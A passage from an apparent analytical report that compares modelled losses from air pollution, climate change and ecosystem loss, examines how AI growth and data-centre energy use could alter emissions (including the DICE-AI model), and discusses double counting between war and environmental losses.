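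The small change from 19% to 17% is only limited reassurance, because the new figure reflects a changed method as well as corrected data. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still doesn't account for correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The EDHEC Climate Institute says its own projections, which use different data, are similar in size. This gives some support for large losses, but an estimate shouldn't rely on the 17% figure until the dispute over its margin of error is settled.

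### What is a lost ecosystem worth?

Economists find nature easiest to value where it helps produce something with a price. For pollination, they multiply the value of a crop by the share of the harvest that depends on insects. If a $10 billion crop would shrink by 40% without insects, they would value pollination at about $4 billion. The true loss is smaller if farmers can hire hives or plant something else, and larger if scarcity drives up food prices. For a fishery, the loss is the fall in the value of the catch minus what the fleet saves on fuel and labour. Timber is harder to value because felling a forest raises income this year and lowers it for decades afterwards.

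In *The Economic Case for Nature*, a 2021 World Bank report, Johnson and colleagues estimated from a model that a collapse of wild pollination, marine fisheries and timber from native forests would lower world GDP in 2030 by 2.3%. The collapse was a test scenario rather than a forecast, so the loss on present trends should be smaller. Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a shortage of pollinators already causes 427,000 deaths a year (range 86,000 to 691,000), because people eat fewer fruits, vegetables and nuts.

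Forests also produce rain. The World Bank estimates, according to the news site KarmActive, that the rainfall lost to deforestation costs the Amazon region $14 billion a year, and that droughts made worse by damaged landscapes cost $379 billion, or about 8% of the world's farm output.

The broadest estimates differ far more. Markandya and Chiabai's estimate of the net loss for 2000, described earlier, ranged from zero to about 2% of GDP. Costanza and colleagues estimated in 2014 that changes in land use since 1997 had destroyed ecosystem services worth $4.3 trillion to $20.2 trillion a year, or about 6% to almost 30% of world GDP. They did not subtract the value of the farms and towns that replaced the ecosystems. They also multiplied values per hectare from local studies by the area of each ecosystem worldwide. This can make the estimate too high or too low, because a hectare of wetland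 may be worth little where wetlands are plentiful and far more where it is all that keeps a city from flooding.

The price of carbon widens the range further. A hectare of tropical forest might hold 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is worth $33,000 at DICE's $66 a tonne and $600,000 at Bilal and Känzig's $1,200. Estimates of a forest's value therefore include all the uncertainty about climate damage, in addition to the uncertainty about the forest's other benefits.

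Most valuations leave out soil organisms, species with no known use, and people's attachment to a landscape. They also assume gradual decline, although a fishery or forest can collapse suddenly once damage passes a threshold. Researchers can draw on thousands of health studies for air pollution and long records of temperature and output for climate change. They have no comparable data for many ecosystem services, so estimates of those losses depend largely on the choice of method.

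### The three harms side by side

Every estimate of deaths and lost income below comes from a model. The last column lists what people have measured. The DICE figures assume warming of 1.4°C now and 2.1°C in 2050.

| Harm | Deaths a year (modelled) | Share of income lost (modelled) | Trend to mid-century (modelled) | Measured inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 7.9 million | 4.7% to 6.5%, outdoor particles only | Risk at each age falls; total deaths stay level or rise | Pollution at monitoring stations, registered deaths |
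| Climate change | No direct count now; about 0.3 million in 2050 from Bressler's path | 0.7% in DICE; about 17% or more in Bilal and Känzig | Rises, to 1.5% of output in DICE | Temperature, GDP, registered deaths |
| Ecosystem loss | 0.43 million from lack of pollinators; no overall count | Zero to 2% net; 6% to almost 30% in Costanza and colleagues | From a net gain of up to 0.5% of GDP to a large loss if ecosystems collapse | Forest area, fish catches, crop yields |

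## How would transformative technology change environmental damage?

The estimates of damage in 2050 mostly assume that the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual rate. A transformative technology would change these estimates in four ways. Computing uses electricity, and power stations that burn fuel emit carbon dioxide and fine particles. Applications of the technology can cut emissions, for example by matching the supply of wind power to demand. A larger economy uses more energy, materials and land. Better forecasts, crops and buildings can reduce the harm from a given amount of warming.

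Researchers have studied applications of AI far more than growth. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies of AI, including 523 that concern the environment. Of these 523, 58% examine particular applications and 11% examine wider changes in the economy and in behaviour. Overall, 82% report mainly good effects, but the share is 92% for studies of applications and 53% for studies of wider changes. Engineers who design a system to save energy will usually report that it does, so the number of favourable studies is poor evidence about the total effect.

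### Computing and its applications

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 1.7% of the global demand of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November, the agency had raised this to 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In the April projection, data centres' emissions double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which is less than 1% of current global emissions.

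AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, even though the energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, they would have done about 15 times as much work. Part of the increase in electricity use came from heavier tasks, such as making video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

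The harm to health depends on what the power stations burn. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States and coal about half in China, and renewables will supply nearly 70% for data centres in the European Union. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated the emissions from power stations, backup generators and chip factories, then used a US government model to estimate the resulting illness and deaths. They projected that American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030, with health costs of up to about $20 billion. Ten times as many deaths would still be less than 0.3% of the 4.9 million that outdoor particles cause worldwide.

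The possible savings are larger than the computing emissions. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) studied electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. They assumed that low-carbon products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. They then estimated how much AI could speed this up by making the products cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain. For example, AI might find proteins that improve the taste of meat substitutes, or cheaper materials for batteries. The estimated savings reach 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. That is 9 to 15 times the emissions the IEA expects from data centres.

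This comparison omits the growth channel. Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, and AI's effects on activities with high emissions. According to the IEA, well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them, but economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% over the same period. The two effects might therefore cancel out even without a transformative change in growth.

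### DICE-AI

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) put all four channels into one model, DICE-AI, which extends the DICE integrated assessment model described in the last section. In its modest case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. In its strong case, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%.

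The first equation describes the AI sector:

**y = A_AI × K_AI^α × L_AI^(1−α)**

Here y is the sector's output, K_AI its capital, L_AI its workers and A_AI its productivity. The exponent α, capital's share of the sector's income, is 0.34. AI capital starts at $0.95 trillion in 2020, and an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in it. The sector employs a fixed 0.3% of the labour force.

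AI then affects the rest of the economy in two ways:

**Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)**

**Growth rate of A = g₀ + θ × (y − y₀) × A^(−β)**

Y is the output of the rest of the economy, K and L are its capital and labour, and A is its productivity. Productivity grows at g₀ unless AI output exceeds y₀, the level already implicit in DICE. Output above that level speeds up productivity growth, and θ sets the strength of the effect. The term A^(−β) reflects new ideas becoming harder to find. In the strong case β is 2, so once productivity has doubled, the same boost takes four times as much extra AI output. AI also automates tasks, which raises γ, capital's share of income, from 0.30 towards a limit of 0.34 in the modest case and 0.40 in the strong case.

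Emissions depend on the amount of capital:

**E = (1 − μ) × (1 − Ω) × (σ_K × K + σ_AI × K_AI)**

The two σ terms are the emissions from each dollar of ordinary and AI capital. AI capital starts at 0.23 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar, including emissions from making the equipment. Ω is the share of emissions that AI applications avoid at no cost, and it can't exceed 10%. Ye and colleagues set its path so that applications save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between Stern and colleagues' range and a lower IEA estimate of 1.4 billion. μ is the share avoided through climate policy, which costs money.

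The last equation gives the share of output lost to warming:

**D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀/K_AI)^0.1736] × 0.00347 × T²**

The second part is the usual DICE damage function, where T is warming in degrees. The bracket represents adaptation, and K₀ is AI capital in 2020. The bracket starts at 1 and falls as AI capital grows, but never below 0.58. It reaches 0.79 when AI capital has grown 54-fold, which Ye and colleagues expect by 2050 with weak climate policy. At 3°C, this would reduce the loss from 3.1% of output to 2.5%, and the 0.58 limit would reduce it to 1.8%. The limit comes from assuming that AI can prevent either half or none of the damage in each sector, such as farming, health or tourism. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet shows how much climate damage AI can prevent.

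The table gives the results for 2100 with weak climate policy, which means a world carbon price that started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The applications row is the total minus the sum of the other rows.

| In 2100, weak policy | No AI | Modest case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
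| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Avoided by applications | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

In the strong case, computing alone emits about as much as the whole world does today. It adds more to emissions than economic growth does, partly because the planner invests so much in AI capital. Emissions also depend on the amount of capital rather than on output, so a rise in productivity adds nothing directly. To keep AI from raising emissions, its applications would have to cut carbon emissions per unit of output by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the strong one.

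### From warming to lost welfare

Ye and colleagues convert the extra warming into a consumption-equivalent loss in five steps:

1. They run DICE-AI with the carbon tax that maximises welfare and record the share of output invested in AI each year.
2. They run it again with the same AI investment but hold temperature to a path from standard DICE, which has no AI. In this ideal world, AI brings growth and adaptation without extra warming.
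3. They compare the ideal world with standard DICE under its own best carbon tax. The difference is the gain from AI.
4. They compare the ideal world with a full run of DICE-AI under a chosen climate policy. The difference is the climate loss.
5. They express every gain and loss as a permanent percentage of consumption in standard DICE under its best tax.

| Permanent change in consumption | Modest case | Strong case |
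|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in the ideal world | 7.62% | 87.18% |
| Loss with weak policy, no adaptation through AI | 2.73% | 25.73% |
| Loss with weak policy and adaptation | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Loss with the best carbon tax, no adaptation | 0.58% | 2.47% |
| Loss with the best carbon tax and adaptation | 0.28% | 0.99% |
| Loss with warming kept below 2°C, and adaptation | 0.81% | 2.60% |

Even after the 23.24% loss is subtracted from the gain, people are still about 64% better off than they would have been without AI. The 23.24% is a share of consumption in the world without AI. As a share of consumption in the ideal world, which is much richer, the loss is about 12%.

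The losses with weak policy also seem to include damage from warming that AI doesn't cause. The ideal world has the same gain under every policy, and its temperature appears to follow standard DICE's path under the best carbon tax, which reaches 2.6°C this century. With weak policy, warming reaches 3.4°C even without AI. Because damage rises with the square of warming, the extra damage in 2100 in the modest case is proportional to 3.5² − 2.6², or 5.5. AI's contribution is 3.5² − 3.4², or 0.7, about an eighth of the total. In the strong case, AI contributes a little over half. The figures of 1.59% and 23.24% therefore measure the combined loss from AI and weak policy. To isolate the effect of the technology, an analyst would have to compare worlds with and without AI under the same policy.

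### Why policy matters more than the computing footprint

In the strong case, adaptation alone reduces the loss only from 25.73% to 23.24%, while a carbon tax alone reduces it to 2.47%. The tax works so well because μ applies to all emissions, including those from computing. By 2100 the best policy in the strong case brings net emissions to zero, so data centres may then use enormous amounts of electricity without warming the climate through carbon dioxide. Computing emits the 40.4 billion tonnes in a scenario where the world builds vast numbers of data centres and never cleans up their power supply.

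Growth also makes limiting warming affordable. In the strong case, keeping warming below 2°C costs about $93 trillion in 2100, or about 2.8% of output (22 cents per dollar of AI investment, which is 12.7% of output). In the modest case, the same calculation gives 2.7%. Strict climate policy raises the best level of AI investment in the strong case from 5.1% of output to 12.7%, because warming would otherwise destroy part of what the investment produces.

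The IEA's scenarios, which come from a much more detailed energy model, also show that policy has a large effect on warming. According to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), warming in 2100 would be about 2.9°C under the policies in force in August 2026, about 2.5°C in the IEA's stated-policies scenario, and below 1.5°C on a path to net-zero emissions in 2050. The gap of at least 1.4°C between the August 2026 policies and the net-zero path is larger than the 0.8°C that AI adds in Ye and colleagues' strong case.

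The best tax in DICE-AI is not especially strict, though. In both cases it is $105 a tonne in 2050, and warming in the strong case still reaches 3.3°C. That much warming looks tolerable because DICE's damage function gives only mild losses from it.

### Weaknesses of the model

Replacing the damage function changes the results far more than changing the assumptions about AI's emissions. Ye and colleagues tried one in which warming slows productivity growth. In the modest case, this raises the loss under weak policy from 1.59% to 15.6%, slightly more than the whole gain from AI, while the loss under the best tax is 1.17%. Discounting matters almost as much. With the very low discount rates that Nicholas Stern used in an earlier review of climate economics, the weak-policy loss in the strong case is 418% of consumption without AI, compared with a gain of 922%.

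The standard damage function is smooth, so it leaves out sudden collapses of an ice sheet or a region's farming. With weak policy, warming in the strong case passes Barrage and Nordhaus's recommended limit of 4°C before 2100 and later peaks at 6.9°C.

In DICE-AI, each dollar of capital becomes cleaner at a rate fixed in advance. The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent an electricity shortage slowing the construction of data centres, or solar power replacing coal because it costs less. AI capital becomes cleaner faster than other capital until 2050 and at the same rate afterwards. That could be too pessimistic about AI capital, since data centres run on electricity, which engineers know how to produce cleanly, while much other capital burns fuel directly.

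Carbon is the only pollutant in the model, so its loss estimates leave out deaths from dirty air. Fast growth could raise or lower those deaths. Higher incomes in poor countries would probably reduce deaths from household smoke, because more families could afford cleaner stoves. Outdoor pollution would get worse if factories and power stations burned more fuel without better filters. A carbon tax set to account for the lives saved by cleaner air would be higher than Ye and colleagues' best tax, and its benefits would begin within years rather than decades.

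Growth in the strong case is also slower than in some transformative scenarios. It doesn't reach 4.1% until 2100, while the examples in earlier sections used 10% for the next 30 years.

### Carbon at 10% growth

Emissions stay level only if carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of output, falls enough to offset growth in output. If output grows by 2% a year, carbon intensity must fall by 2% a year. At 10% growth it must fall by 9%, and at 30% growth by 23%. The world economy's carbon intensity has recently fallen by about 1.8% a year, according to Ye and colleagues. Electricity is becoming cleaner faster than most of the economy, but its carbon intensity is on course to fall by only 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2027.

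If output grew by 10% a year while carbon intensity kept falling by 1.8% a year, emissions would rise by 8% a year and be ten times as high after 30 years. Starting from 40 billion tonnes a year, they would total about 4,500 billion tonnes over that period. Climate scientists' central estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so this would add about 2°C to the warming so far. If emissions stayed at 40 billion tonnes a year, they would add about 0.5°C.

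The first of these futures is unlikely, because 4,500 billion tonnes is probably more than all known reserves of fossil fuel would release if burned. Companies would have to find and extract far more coal, oil and gas, at ten times today's rate. An economy that grows this fast will need other sources of energy within a few decades, whatever its climate policy, and the damage depends on how much fossil fuel it burns before then.

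### Waste heat

Clean energy could still warm the planet if people used enough of it, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use about 19 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.037 watts per square metre, too little to affect world temperature much. If energy use rose a hundredfold, the heat would be 3.7 watts per square metre. In the DICE model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by 3°C. By the same equations, the waste heat would eventually warm it by 2.8°C, with more than half of that warming arriving within about ten years.

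| Yearly growth in non-solar energy use | Years to a tenfold rise (0.3°C) | Years to a hundredfold rise (2.8°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 233 |
| 5% | 47 | 94 |
| 10% | 24 | 48 |
| 15% | 16 | 33 |
| 30% | 9 | 18 |

The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have become heat at the Earth's surface, such as energy from fossil fuels, nuclear fission or fusion. Wind turbines add almost no heat, because the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels add little on a dark roof. On bright desert sand, which reflects much of the sunlight, a dark panel can absorb enough extra light to add about as much energy in heat as it generates in electricity.

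Energy use could grow much more slowly than the economy. The IEA expects AI to raise output mainly in knowledge-based services and in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy. If energy use grows half as fast as output, the 5% and 15% rows describe economies growing at 10% and 30%. But an economy full of robots, factories and data centres might need more energy per dollar of output than today's service industries.

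If energy use grew 10% a year for 30 years, it would multiply by 17 and its waste heat would eventually add about 0.5°C, a small item in an estimate covering that period. Growth of 30% a year could not last that long, because it would multiply energy use about 2,600-fold and make the Earth far too hot to live on. Unlike carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, waste heat stops when the energy use stops.

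### Land and materials

Solar power largely avoids the heat problem but needs land. A panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 40 watts per square metre over day and night. At that rate, panels covering about 0.3% of the world's land could supply as much energy as people use today. Supplying a few times that much would still take little land compared with farming, but a hundredfold increase would take roughly a third of the world's land. Better panels, floating panels or panels in space could reduce the area needed on land.

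Food may affect ecosystems more than energy does. Livestock and the crops that feed them occupy roughly three-quarters of the world's farmland. If AI helped companies make meat substitutes that people preferred to meat, as in one of Stern and colleagues' examples, farmers could return huge areas to forest and grassland. If higher incomes instead led billions of people to eat more beef, farms would probably expand into remaining forests.

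Stern and colleagues cite a projection that global resource use will rise by 60% by 2060. Over 40 years, this is about 1.2% a year. If the economy grows by 3% a year, each 1% of growth adds about 0.4% to resource use. If that ratio held and the economy grew by 10% a year, resource use would rise by 60% in about 12 years. Mines for copper, lithium and iron would expand several times faster than regulators and local communities are used to.

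No model comparable to DICE-AI estimates these losses. In Carmeno and colleagues' review, fewer than 5% of the environmental studies considered water, and studies of land, materials and biodiversity were also rare. Studies of these subjects tended to be less favourable to AI than studies of energy and carbon. Markandya and Chiabai's method, which subtracts the value of new farms from the value of lost ecosystems, would become less reliable in a transformative scenario. If food became very cheap, the new farms would be worth less, while people, being richer, would value the remaining forests more.

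### Could clean technology win unaided?

The opposing view is that a transformative technology would cut environmental damage by making clean energy abundant. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, with more than 600 of them coming from solar panels. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that, if governments carry out the policies they have announced, by 2035 renewables could supply half of the world's electricity and solar could produce more than coal. AI could speed up the growth of clean energy by designing better batteries, and robots could lower the cost of building power lines and solar farms.

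Abundant energy could also undo some past damage. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air need roughly 2 megawatt-hours of energy per tonne. Removing 40 billion tonnes a year would take 80,000 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the world's present electricity use. If clean electricity supply started at today's total use and grew 10% a year for 30 years, this removal would take about a sixth of it.

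But electricity demand could grow as well. It is expected to rise by 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,030 terawatt-hours. The expected growth in renewables roughly covers that, so fossil fuel use stays about level. If demand grew by 10%, it would rise by 2,860 terawatt-hours in the first year. The same growth in renewables would cover only about a third of that, and coal and gas would probably supply much of the rest.

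Whether clean technology overtakes dirty technology without government help depends partly on where researchers choose to work. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy that produces goods from clean and dirty inputs:

**Y = [Y_c^((σ−1)/σ) + Y_d^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Y_c and Y_d are the clean and dirty inputs, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Researchers improve whichever kind of technology brings more profit. For small improvements, the comparison is approximately

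**Clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(σ−1))**

A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, η_c and η_d are the chances that research on each succeeds, and α is the share of machines in production. When σ is above 1, the more advanced technology has the larger market, so it attracts more research and pulls further ahead. If dirty technology starts with a large lead, the market alone makes that lead grow.

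AI could break this pattern if it helped clean research more than dirty research. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Environment through Technical Change* (Pham and Le, 2024) adds AI to the model and cites a finding that AI benefits clean production three times as much as dirty production. Suppose this means that η_c is three times η_d, that clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and that α is one-third. With σ at 3, the ratio of clean to dirty profits is 3 × 0.5^1.33, or 1.2, so researchers choose clean technology unaided. With σ at 10, the ratio is 3 × 0.5^6, or 0.05, so they choose dirty technology. For researchers to choose clean technology unaided, it would have to be at least 44% as productive as dirty technology in the first case and 83% in the second.

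Pham and Le conclude that AI alone may not prevent an environmental disaster, partly because it also improves dirty production, but that it can with temporary government intervention. A temporary policy can be enough because researchers keep choosing clean technology once it is more advanced than dirty technology. Clean and dirty inputs must also be close enough substitutes. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, dirty production eventually stops growing without further intervention only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in this example.

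In electricity, clean technology may already attract more research than dirty technology, since solar panels now produce some of the cheapest power in the world. But solar panels became cheap after decades of subsidies, so their success is at least as good an argument for temporary help as for leaving the market alone. Aircraft, steel and cement are further behind because their clean alternatives are still expensive.

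Clean technology can also overtake dirty technology too late to prevent much of the damage. Suppose clean energy starts at a quarter of the size of dirty energy and grows by 20% a year, while dirty energy grows by 10%. Clean energy overtakes dirty energy after 16 years, but by then dirty energy use is 4.6 times its starting level. If a carbon tax held dirty energy at its starting level, and clean energy still grew by 20%, clean energy would overtake it in about 8 years without any rise in pollution.

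## Can the losses from war and environmental damage simply be added?

Adding separate estimates of losses from war and environmental damage can give a wrong total because some harms appear in both estimates, each problem can make the other worse, and large percentage losses of consumption can't be summed the way deaths can.

### Harms that appear in both estimates

Wars ruin water, forests and farmland, so adding an estimate of war losses to an estimate of environmental losses may count the same damage twice. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* (Levy, 2025) reports that a cholera outbreak during Yemen's civil war caused more than 1.2 million cases and 3,000 deaths in its first six months. Both an estimate of war deaths and an estimate of the harm from dirty water would include those deaths. The paper also reports that in Vietnam, bombs and the herbicide Agent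 Orange destroyed mangrove forests, and the bomb craters filled with water and bred the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Analysts can prevent double counting by tracing each harm back through its causes and counting it once, under the earliest cause that the estimate covers. Stopping at causes the estimate covers keeps them from tracing harms back to poverty or old colonial borders.

If a nuclear war causes cooling and famine, all the famine deaths count as war deaths because war is the earliest cause, even though a climate model calculates them. The environmental estimate must then use temperatures from a world without the war's soot.

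Displaced farmers are a harder case. Suppose that warming causes a drought, farmers move onto herders' land, and the fighting that follows kills 2,000 people. Warming is the earliest cause, but it only made the fighting more likely. If the drought raised the chance of fighting from 10% to 12%, the relative risk R is 1.2. Under the formula used for air pollution deaths, (R − 1)/R, a sixth of the deaths, or about 333, are attributed to warming and the other 1,667 to war. If shelling had driven the farmers out instead, all the losses, including the abandoned fields, would count as war losses.

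The rule gives a correct total, but it doesn't show how many deaths a government could prevent. Suppose a drought alone would kill 10,000 people, a war alone would kill 20,000, and the two together kill 50,000 because the war blocks food aid. Preventing the drought would save 30,000 people and preventing the war would save 40,000, which adds up to 70,000, more than the number who died. If the drought came first, the rule assigns 30,000 deaths to it and 20,000 to the war, but a government deciding whether to seek a ceasefire needs the figure of 40,000.

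Air pollution deaths and indirect war deaths also overlap, because the main estimates of both use death rates from the Global Burden of Disease study. A child in a war zone who dies of pneumonia can count as both an indirect war death and a death from household smoke. Jawad and colleagues' total works out at about 1 million indirect deaths a year. If air pollution contributes to one in eight of them, as it does for deaths worldwide, the two estimates share about 130,000 deaths a year. That is under 2% of air pollution deaths but an eighth of indirect war deaths. The smoke was usually there before the war, so under the rule these count as air pollution deaths.

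### Does warming cause war?

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies of climate and violence. They used only studies that compare each place with itself at different times, as Jawad and colleagues do in their work on war deaths. They also left out results that held income constant. Heat can lead to conflict by making people poorer, so holding income constant would hide that part of the effect.

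Their median estimates imply that a shift of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall raises the frequency of conflict between groups by 14% and of violence between individuals by 4%. A standard deviation is roughly the typical departure from the local average. They expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050.

Twenty-six researchers disputed these results in *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014). They pointed out that 19 of the 22 studies of modern conflict between groups included African countries, so the studies were far from independent. The sample also mixed land seizures and urban riots with civil wars. For the country-level effect of rainfall on civil conflict, it used one published result and omitted later studies with conflicting results. When the researchers reran the analysis on civil conflicts alone,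 with all the main climate measures from each study, the effect fell to 3.5%, with a range that included large effects in both directions. They didn't regard 3.5% as the true effect either, because they doubted that averaging such different studies means much. Hsiang and colleagues replied with a list of alleged errors. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) conceded a minor coding mistake but maintained their criticism.

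The original team's estimates have since come down. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) put the effect on conflict between groups at 11.3%. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, a later update with a far larger sample, found smaller average effects that were still statistically significant.

The table converts these percentages into additional deaths per year, assuming that deaths rise in proportion to the frequency of conflict and that the effects of each standard deviation of warming compound. The baseline is the roughly 150,000 people killed in 2025 by organised violence outside the war between Russia and Ukraine.

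| Effect per standard deviation | Extra violent deaths a year after two | Extra violent deaths a year after four |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Buhaug and colleagues) | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 11.3% (Burke and colleagues) | 36,000 | 80,000 |
| 14% (Hsiang and colleagues) | 45,000 | 103,000 |

With two indirect deaths for each violent one, the highest estimate is about 310,000 deaths, close to the number of heat deaths that Bressler's path implies for 2050. The 310,000 estimate may be too high, because most of the evidence comes from temporary changes in weather, and people have more time to adapt to lasting ones.

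Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 leading researchers for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, including some who had argued on opposite sides, to find out where the two camps agreed. They interviewed each researcher for six to eight hours and then brought the group together for two days. The researchers' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent fighting had mattered much more.

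| Situation | Chance that climate substantially raises conflict risk | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to date | 5% of conflicts | 0% to 15% |
| About 2°C of warming | 13% | – |
| About 4°C of warming | 26% | 10% to 50% |

The 13% and 26% are the probabilities of a substantial increase, so they don't mean that 2°C of warming would cause 13% more wars. The experts assumed that societies stay as rich and as well governed as they are today, which a transformative technology would change. They thought there was a 67% chance that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related risk today, and a 57% chance at 4°C of warming.

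In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme also objects that the study blurs "climate" with climate change. This matters for the accounts because a war that follows a natural drought is not a result of environmental damage. The 3% to 20% figure includes natural droughts and heatwaves, so it is too high as a measure of the damage people have done through emissions.

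The same caution applies to a study of conflicts from 1950 to 2023, published in May 2026. It links armed conflict to two natural climate cycles, El Niño and a similar one in the Indian Ocean, according to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* reports that the extra risk in El Niño years comes mainly from regions that turn drier, with no credible effect where El Niño brings rain. If drought drives the risk, projections should track local rainfall and water supplies as well as global temperature.

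Long-run trends are weaker evidence. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) notes that 2024 had a record 61 civil and interstate conflicts and that the last ten years were the warmest on record, but many other things also changed over that decade.

Analysts could multiply the rate of civil conflict in 2050 by a number between 1 and 1.5, a range that covers most of these results. None of this research measures how warming affects the chance of war between great powers, and such wars account for most of the expected deaths.

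### What war adds to warming

The Initiative on GHG Accounting of War, a research group led by the carbon accountant Lennard de Klerk, estimated that the first three years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine caused emissions equal to about 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Roughly a third came from the fighting, and much of the rest came from rebuilding and fires in forests and fields.

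The emissions come to about 77 million tonnes a year, which do $14 billion of harm at Rennert and colleagues' social cost of carbon of $185 a tonne. The war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths cost $947 billion, or 67 times as much as a year's emissions. At $1.3 million each, about what the World Bank's figures imply for a death from air pollution, they cost $123 billion, or nearly nine times as much. Even at Bilal and Känzig's disputed $1,200 a tonne, a year's emissions cost $92 billion, less than the deaths at either value.

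The gap is narrower when both losses are counted in lives, without discounting or lower values for deaths in poor countries. At Bressler's very uncertain rate of one death for every 4,434 tonnes, a year of the war's emissions would kill about 17,000 people over the rest of the century. That is nearly a fifth as many as the violence killed in 2025.

Armies also emit greenhouse gases in peacetime. Parkinson and Cottrell estimated in 2022, for Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, that militaries and their suppliers produce about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gases, or 2.75 billion tonnes a year. They had to extrapolate from a few countries because most armed forces publish little emissions data. At $185 a tonne, the harm is about $510 billion a year, equal to 18% of military spending. World emissions totals come largely from fuel statistics, so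 they already include most of these emissions. An analyst who counts the harm as a military loss has to subtract it from climate losses to avoid double counting.

War and warming therefore don't reinforce each other in a runaway loop, at least through emissions. Thirty years of a war like the one in Ukraine would emit 2.3 billion tonnes and warm the world by about 0.001°C. Thirty years of military emissions at today's rate would add about 0.04°C. War could do more harm to the climate by making governments unwilling to cooperate on cutting emissions.

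### Why large percentages don't add

Suppose that people would give up 30% of their consumption forever to be rid of war alone, and 30% to be rid of environmental catastrophes alone. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that people would give up less than 60% to be rid of both.

In their model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random and independently, and each one permanently cuts consumption by a random percentage. With γ at 2, expected welfare takes the form −1/(C × D), where C is today's consumption and D combines growth, discounting and the danger from catastrophes. More danger means a lower D. Say that removing war raises D by a, and that removing environmental catastrophes raises it by b. The largest share of consumption worth paying to remove war, w, is the one that leaves C × D unchanged:

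**(1 − w) × (D + a) = D, so 1/(1 − w) = 1 + a/D**

If w is 30%, then 1/(1 − w) is 1.43, and a/D is 0.43. The same goes for b/D. Removing both problems raises D by a + b, so

**1/(1 − w for both) = 1 + 0.43 + 0.43 = 1.86, and w for both = 46%**

Martin and Pindyck's general formula sums (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 across catastrophes, which gives the same answer when γ is 2. Their example includes seven catastrophes, among them a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. The values of removing each one alone sum to 46% of consumption, but removing all seven together is worth 34%.

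The total is smaller than the sum because each 30% figure applies when the other problem remains. If environmental catastrophes are likely to make people poor, each unit of consumption that peace would save is worth more to them. Once people have paid to remove one problem, removing the other is worth only 23% of their remaining consumption.

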